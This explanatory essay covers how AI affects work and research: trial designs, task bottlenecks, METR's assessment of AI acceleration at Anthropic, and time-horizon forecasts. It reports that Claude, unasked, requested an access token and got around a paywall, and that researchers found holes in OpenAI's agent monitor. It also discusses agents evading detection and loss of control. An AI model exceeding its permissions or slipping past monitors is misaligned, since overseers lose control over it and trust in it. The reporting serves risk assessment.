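### How could a trial measure it now?

METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to take part. It could also give everyone the same tasks, which would stop people from holding tasks back, but the tasks would then be less like their usual work. Or it could assign each person to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. This would make it less tempting to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join.

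The control group also has to work without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in online studies can easily use AI when they aren't supposed to, and recommends checking throughout the trial whether participants use the tools assigned to them.

An employer can solve some of these problems. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) describes a one-day trial at a large IT company in India, registered in August 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 6,806 employees to no AI, weaker AI or stronger AI, although they expected only about 5,000 to attend. The company removed everyone's existing AI tools, and employees learned their group only when they logged in, so they couldn't stay away because they had been refused AI. Each employee had 14 programming tasks, half described in formal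 instructions and half in an interview with a non-technical stakeholder. The researchers have not posted results.

This design prevents people from choosing their tasks, but the researchers removed tasks that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given the formal instructions. AI could save a lot of time on those tasks, so leaving them out could lower the measured uplift, much as METR's developers did by holding tasks back. The trial also grades the work with hidden software tests, so it can't show whether a colleague would accept the code.

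A better trial would probably have an employer control access to AI while employees did their ordinary work. A manager would list the tasks before anyone knew who would have AI, and the researchers would then choose at random who could use it for several weeks. They would count unfinished tasks as well as finished ones, have reviewers judge the work without knowing whether AI was used, and include any time colleagues later spent fixing it.

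Few companies would take AI away from many employees for that long. A company could instead take it away from a small group for a short period and randomly assign everyone else to an older or a newer model. Far fewer people would refuse to take part, and comparing the models would show how much more work people finish when the time horizon of their AI doubles.

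## Why can a job remain when AI can do many of its tasks?

A job remains as long as some part of it still needs a person and somebody is willing to pay for the result. A software engineer writes code, but also agrees with colleagues on what to build and is responsible when the software fails. If AI takes over the coding, the engineer's job changes. The company may then want more or fewer engineers, depending on how the tasks fit together and what it costs to rearrange them.

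### How much faster can the whole job get?

Suppose an accountant works 40 hours a week and spends half of them preparing reports. If AI makes that half ten times faster, the reports take 2 hours instead of 20. The other work still takes 20 hours, so the same week's work now takes 22 hours, and the accountant is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the reports took no time, the accountant would be only twice as fast.

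In general, if a share a of the work becomes k times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

times faster. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. He argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps little if part of each program has to run in sequence.

Once AI does its share of a job ten times faster, further increases in its speed add little to the speed of the whole job, while giving it a larger share adds much more. At ten times the speed, raising AI's share from 50% of the job to 80% increases the overall speedup from 1.8 times to 3.6 times. A longer time horizon could increase AI's share if the remaining work consists of longer tasks of the same kind, but not if it consists of meetings.

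The formula assumes that every unit of output needs as much of the slow work as before. Readers of Kwa's note on Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code discussed this assumption. If programmers spent half their time on other work, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work, no coding tool could more than double their code output. An eightfold rise would be possible only if the other work had taken up at most an eighth of their time. Otherwise, AI must have sped up the other work too, or the additional code must need less of it. One commenter suggested that a company may now test product ideas more easily but find good ones about as often as before. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

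### When one task makes another more valuable

The slow tasks can become more valuable when AI does the others well, though the formula treats them only as a hindrance. The standard model comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the rest, so one bad task can ruin the whole product. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply the model to AI in *O-Ring Automation* (2026).

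A $10,000 project might have five tasks, each with a 90% chance of going right, and be worthless if any of them goes wrong. All five go right 59% of the time. If AI does four of them flawlessly, the project succeeds whenever the person doing the fifth gets it right, which is 90% of the time. Raising that person's success rate to 95% then adds $500 to the project's expected value, compared with $328 without AI. The person also has more time for the fifth task because AI does the other four. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' incomes.

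Automating the other four tasks also gives the employer a stronger reason to automate the fifth. A machine that did the fifth task perfectly would have added $656 before and would add $1,000 now. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may therefore do best to automate several tasks together, even if the technology improves smoothly. A job could survive years of partial automation and then disappear quickly.

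Bank tellers are the usual example of a job that remained after some of its tasks were automated. David Autor, in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), reports that the number of tellers in the US rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, even as cash machines spread. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers handled less cash and sold more of the bank's other services.

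But the number of tellers has since fallen steeply, as customers moved to banking on their phones and banks closed branches. Cash machines had taken over only one of the teller's tasks within a branch, whereas phone banking removed much of the need to visit a branch at all. This is the main weakness of the argument from interdependent tasks, because the tasks depend on one another only as long as the firm keeps organising the work in the same way.

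### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

When AI speeds up the early stages of scientific research more than the later ones, untested hypotheses can pile up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of specialised AI models and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

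Seven hours is a substantial saving, which would make a scientist with a 45-hour week about 1.2 times as fast. But suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test all ten. If AI lets it think of 15 and test 11, it produces 50% more ideas but only 10% more results, and its backlog of untested ideas grows by four a month. The backlog has some value, since the laboratory can choose the most promising ideas to test.

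Other evidence also suggests that AI helps least with experiments. Hall makes this point about the same survey in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academics who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Codreanu told Gamble in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not be very good at yet.

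The survey does not show that AI caused the 41%, because it relies on scientists' own estimates and a backlog can grow for other reasons, such as a cut in laboratory funding. But if AI had sped up every stage equally, there would be no obvious reason for so many more backlogs to grow than shrink.

### Has AI sped up research at Anthropic?

An AI company should face fewer of these obstacles than a laboratory because its experiments run on computers, it owns the code, and its staff know the models well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much such a company has gained from AI.

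According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

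Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that drop: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Unreleased models matter as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, instead of a lasting change of pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

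METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress has doubled, its pace without AI would be 1.2 times what it used to be. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Most of the gain must therefore come from people working with AI.

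Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up its competitors. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The missing details on bottlenecks matter especially because readers can't see which ones METR considered. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

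Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress, and only the algorithms now improve faster, they have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra assumes they improve two to three times as fast, to allow for uncertainty. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

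Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, and progress rises with the square root of each. Doubling the rate of progress through labour alone therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Anthropic's staff informally report an about twelvefold speed-up.

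That conclusion is much less certain than the doubling it starts from. If total progress were only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps would give a labour speed-up of about three. Under the bottleneck formula, people can become ten times as fast only if AI speeds up more than 90% of what they used to do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even for a fourfold speed-up, AI would have to be as useful as staff who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The post describes this as very unlikely for Claude Mythos. Self-reports don't settle the question either, because people overstated their gains in METR's trial and survey.

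Still, even a 1.4-fold increase in a whole company's rate of progress would be large. That increase would be on benchmarks, though, and METR says their link to wider abilities is uncertain.

### What does it cost to fit AI into an organisation?

Most employers are less ready to use AI agents than Anthropic is. Before an agent can do a job's tasks, it needs the data and permissions that a new employee would get, and the data may be misleading. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis from the health-records company Epic. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. To discover such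 a fault, a hospital has to test the tool on its own patients, which takes staff and time.

Giving AI agents permissions creates a security problem. Bot Mutiny reports that during an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude requested an access token and got around a paywall, without being asked, to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia. Anthropic says that Claude saw no individual voters' records. An employer who worries about such behaviour has to restrict what agents can reach and monitor what they do, and the monitoring needs testing too. In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems.

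Some of the knowledge an agent needs exists only in employees' heads. *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), describes a company that captured some of it. The company gave about 1,600 of its roughly 5,000 customer-support workers an AI assistant trained on past conversations, including those of its best workers. Those with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the newest workers gained the most. But this company already had written records of its conversations and their outcomes. A mechanic who can hear which pump is about to fail has usually left no such record, so someone would have to create one.

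Employers also stay responsible for what their AI does. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. A bank or hospital could owe far more for an AI's mistake, so it has good reason to keep a person who approves each decision, even if that person rarely changes one.

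Retraining and new procedures may take longest. Narayanan and Kapoor, drawing on the economic historian Paul David, give the example of factory electrification. Factory owners at first gained little from replacing steam with electricity. The large gains came when they rearranged their factories around the flow of production, nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The new layout also required different training and management.

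### Do institutions set the pace, or can agents do the integration too?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than progress in its capabilities will. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, call AI transformative, and think institutions should change. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They criticise people who accept that delay without asking whether regulators and researchers could make the trials faster.

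They also doubt that agents can yet do open-ended work well enough to remove such obstacles. In their first tests of whether agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the tests with better models.

The strongest reply is that agents can do the integration themselves. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, a capable agent could connect old databases, interview staff about how they work, write the new procedures and train people to use them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that an employer could take on like a new colleague and that would use the same software and messaging as everyone else. Such an agent would need much less preparation than today's tools.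 If it arrived while employers were still struggling to integrate weaker models, its effects would come suddenly. New companies could move even faster because they have no old procedures to replace.

This reply is persuasive for costs that consist of work on a computer. Connecting databases is programming, which agents already do well, and METR's findings suggest that a company that controls its own procedures can gain a great deal from agents before they work alone. Cotra thinks the gains could compound as better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

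The reply is weaker where somebody outside the company has to agree, or where the delay is physical. An agent may be able to write an application to a drug regulator in an afternoon, but it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years. Kapoor and colleagues raise the possibility of testing drugs in computer simulations instead. Agents could help build the simulations, but regulators would have to decide when to trust them.

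## What can a time horizon still tell us about future work?

The main defence of METR's chart is that the growth rate of time horizons can be informative even if their level is wrong by a large factor. If every time horizon on the chart were ten times too long for ordinary work, agents would still come to manage tasks of any given length, but later, and we could estimate the delay from the growth rate.

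Thomas Kwa defends the chart on these grounds in his note for METR (2026). He thinks the most important results of the March 2025 paper were that time horizons doubled every six to seven months, and that a straight extrapolation reaches one-month tasks (167 working hours) in 2030. Neither result depends much on any one model. The trend would look much the same whether GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of half a second or three seconds. Kwa also says that he and his colleagues did only enough work to establish the trend, because tasks and human timings were so expensive. As a result, they have too little data for some finer comparisons.

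This is a good defence of the trend on METR's own tasks, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports it. But a forecast about work also requires the gap between performance on the benchmark and performance at work to stay steady.

### How far does work lag behind the benchmark?

Suppose benchmark time horizons are g times as long as in-use horizons, and both double every d months. In-use horizons then reach today's benchmark level after

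d × log₂ g

months. Naam's factor of 33 is just over five doublings. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which makes the lag 18 months. With a doubling time of seven months, it is 35. The table adds two smaller gaps: the twelvefold one between METR's and OpenAI's figures at 50% success, and a fivefold one, which is about what remains of Naam's 33 if METR's testers needed an extra hour to get oriented.

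| Benchmark horizon ÷ in-use horizon | Lag if both double every 3.6 months | Lag if both double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 12 | 13 months | 25 months |
| 33 | 18 months | 35 months |

If the gap is constant, even a very large error in the level delays the forecast date by at most three years, and probably by much less.

If in-use horizons instead double only every 7.2 months while the benchmark horizon still doubles every 3.6, the gap doubles every 7.2 months. It would grow from a factor of 33 to over 1,000 in three years. In-use horizons would take 36 months to reach today's benchmark level, and two more months to match each further month of progress on the benchmark.

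Kwa once expected something close to this. In April 2025 he guessed that time horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that companies can train on, and every seven months on more realistic ones.

The evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics suggests a growing gap, but models improved about as fast on the messier half of METR's tasks as on the cleaner half. OpenAI's in-use horizons are also mixed. The 80% horizon barely grew between March and October 2026, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. If the benchmark horizon doubled every 3.6 months over the same period, the gap at 50% was growing slowly and would take about 13 months to double.

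But the record of time horizons in actual use consists of two measurements, taken seven months apart at one company whose researchers were changing what they delegated. If a single October success rate were off by two percentage points in either direction, the doubling time of the 50% time horizon could be anywhere from 4.3 to 6.5 months.

These differences matter a lot for distant dates. OpenAI's 50% in-use horizon, 2 hours 13 minutes, is 6.2 doublings short of a working month. It would reach that length in August 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, in May 2029 if it doubled every five months, and in July 2030 if it doubled every 7.2 months. At its pace from March to October, the 80% horizon would take about 18 years to reach a working month, but that figure isn't credible because it rests on only two measurements.

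On its time-horizon page, METR expects time horizons at higher reliability levels to follow the same trend as the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. The similarity was less clear in early 2026. Readers of *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, noticed that the 80% figures had returned to a slower pace after o3 while the 50% figures kept climbing. One suggested that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures, and another pointed out that some METR staff suspected the same.

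### What would it take to get from test tasks to real projects?

A model that can do a one-month test task can't necessarily do a one-month project. We can express part of the difference as extra doublings of the time horizon. In the March 2025 paper, 80% time horizons were about five times shorter than 50% ones. If employees also work ten times as fast as METR's outsiders, an employer who wants 80% success on an employee's month of work needs a model with a 50% time horizon of about 50 months, rather than one month. That is 5.6 more doublings, which would take about 40 months at the older doubling time of seven months, or 20 months at the newer one.

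The factor of ten is probably too high for long tasks, where getting oriented takes up a smaller share of the time. But the calculation also leaves out messiness. Kwa and colleagues gave their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Nobody knows how many doublings of the time horizon it would take for models to go from tasks that score 3 to tasks that score 12, or whether longer time horizons on clean tasks would get them there at all.

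An agent doesn't have to be perfect to replace a single employee, because people also fail at messy projects. But when an employee gets stuck, a colleague with different skills can often help, whereas copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places. A company that relied on one model might have nobody to do the parts that model can't do.

### Is every doubling the same amount of progress?

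Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in capability. Temperature has such a scale, since a rise of one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but test scores don't provide one for ability. A student who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, but isn't 50% better.

Lewis shows that treating hours as a unit of capability leads to odd conclusions. He gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If hours measured capability, that one upgrade, a gain of 426 minutes, would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

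He suspects that the exponential curve comes from people more than from AI, because the time a person needs rises exponentially as tasks get harder. On METR's suite, each additional 6% of tasks that a model completes roughly doubles its time horizon, so a steady rise in the score appears on the chart as exponential growth.

This is a strong objection to saying that AI becomes twice as capable every few months, but a weaker one to forecasting. We can predict when agents will complete month-long tasks like METR's as long as the doublings continue at a regular pace, however much capability each one adds. The lag calculation doesn't need a scale of capability either, because it compares the dates at which two curves reach the same number of hours.

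Lewis also questions whether progress sped up in 2024. The trend steepened around when the leading models had mastered METR's shortest tasks and were moving on to HCAST. Those longer tasks have many steps, which magnifies small improvements. For example, if a model's success rate on each of 100 steps rises from 99% to 99.5%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 37% to 61%. Steady progress could therefore have looked like an acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index also steepened in 2024, but Lewis points out that many new reasoning benchmarks appeared around then, so the two measures may share a flaw.

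He considers this explanation far from proven. Even if he is right, the faster rate could still be the better one to extrapolate for long tasks, because those have many steps too. But the faster rate would no longer be good evidence that AI was improving faster in general, including at work unlike METR's tasks.

### How have earlier forecasts done?

Some forecasters underestimated the trend. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days, or five and a half months, over the following two years. Their doubling time has so far been a little over four months, judging by the rise from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to 27 hours in November 2026, though METR used different tasks for the two figures. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow to a seven-month doubling time in 2026 or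 2027, once reinforcement learning used so much computing power that companies could no longer expand it as quickly. By METR's November figures, this slowdown hadn't happened yet.

Greenblatt thought it would probably take about two more years to get from 80% success on one-month benchmark tasks to fully automating research engineering. Progress on the benchmark was faster than he forecast, but that doesn't show whether his two-year estimate was wrong.

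Cotra had a similar experience with her own forecast. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. By early March, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Cotra decided she had been much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

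METR reported 27 hours in November, close to her January guess. But she was predicting results on tasks like those in the old suite, and METR's new tasks are harder, so the comparison doesn't show which of her two forecasts was better. Anyone who extrapolates the chart has this problem, because METR may have had to replace the tasks by the time a forecast comes due.

### Why do the AI Futures Project's dates move so much?

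The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has used time horizons to forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. By its definition, that happens when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for such forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

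The assumed shape of growth can matter even more. An AI that could do everything people can do might have no limit on its time horizon, so some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. Ten doublings take 40 months if they all take equally long, 64 months if each takes 10% longer than the last, and 26 months if each takes 10% less time. If doublings keep getting 10% shorter, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

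Kwa notes that changing one such parameter in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for estimating it. METR found that an exponential fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity on a fixed date. This is evidence against a strong speed-up before then, but it doesn't rule out a later one.

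By August the forecasters had become more critical of their method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that the method has "huge weaknesses". They don't know how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about the shape of growth. Their median dates ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

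They now prefer to extrapolate uplift. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028. This method avoids choosing a time horizon, but it requires knowing today's uplift, which is also hard to measure. If the starting speedup is 1.2 times instead of 2, roughly the upper end of METR's late-2025 results, the same calculation gives May 2029.

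A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the three methods aren't independent, because they all feed into the same model of AI progress.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates forward again (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They now think an AI that could replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their biggest reason was METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. These forecasts may be right, but they no longer depend mainly on time horizons.

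### Could the metric understate what AI will do?

An agent's time horizon does not limit the total amount of work it can take over. Suppose 100 people each answer 40 customer emails a day, spending 12 minutes on each. That is 800 hours of labour a day, but no task takes longer than 12 minutes. An agent that could answer those emails reliably might replace most of that labour, even if it could not do any task that takes a person a day.

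The metric also doesn't reflect that agents tend to be faster and cheaper than people at the tasks they complete, or that one person can run several agents at once.

Cotra thinks long projects may be easier for agents than their length suggests. Teams can split a month-long software project into parts, and they nearly always split projects that take years of labour. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might plan a much larger project and assign the parts to others. She doubts that this would fully work, because people work better when they understand the whole project, and dividing up a six-month project well might itself be a two-month task. Still, agents could write far more plans and records than a human team would, because they cost little to run and can keep doing tedious work.

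Agents might also do a job in another way that no person would, by brute force. A programmer trying to speed up software might test three ideas in an afternoon, while an agent with an automatic speed test could try thousands overnight. The human time for the task is based on the programmer's approach, so it can make the task look harder for the agent than it is.

METR's setup may also understate what a model can do. METR chooses each model's tools, fixes obvious problems using a small set of practice tasks, and checks whether its limit on text was too low. But a company that spent months adapting an agent to one kind of work might get much better results. In March, Cotra noted that agents had already written a C compiler and adapted a large game to run on a new system. These projects would have taken people weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured time horizons. However, the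 projects were extremely well specified, so they are better evidence of what agents can do with good instructions than of what they can do in ordinary jobs.

### Does it matter whether the forecast is about danger or jobs?

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its capabilities work as aiming to better predict abilities that could lead to loss of control, where people could no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. METR also prioritizes evaluating models when the results will help assess risks from AI acting autonomously. Predicting employment was not the main purpose of its evaluations.

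A low success rate can be alarming in that context, because a single success may do serious harm. An agent with a 5% chance of breaking into a protected system on each attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts. An employer would have little use for an agent that failed 95% of the time, unless checking its work cost almost nothing.

Lewis similarly distinguishes an autopilot, which is useless unless it is almost perfectly reliable, from scientific breakthroughs, where even rare successes could transform a field. Most jobs fall in between.

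The same fitted curve therefore gives very different task lengths depending on which success rate matters. For a model with a 27-hour time horizon and an average slope, the success rate is 80% on tasks of 5.4 hours and 20% on tasks of about 134 hours. The 5.4-hour figure is more relevant to an employer, and the 134-hour figure to someone worried about rare successes. Both are calculated from the fitted curve rather than measured separately.

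METR's use of outsiders is also less of a problem for assessing some risks. An employer wants to compare an agent with employees who know the company's systems. But an agent that breaks into another organisation's network is itself an outsider, so the time a skilled outsider would need is a sensible measure of the break-in's difficulty.

Reliability can still matter for dangerous tasks. An agent with a 95% chance of avoiding detection at each of 20 points gets through all of them 36% of the time, and a failed attempt may alert people who can stop it. METR's original tasks had no defenders who reacted to what the agent did. A long time horizon is therefore a good reason to test a model for specific dangerous abilities, with realistic defences in place, but it can't show by itself that the model has those abilities.
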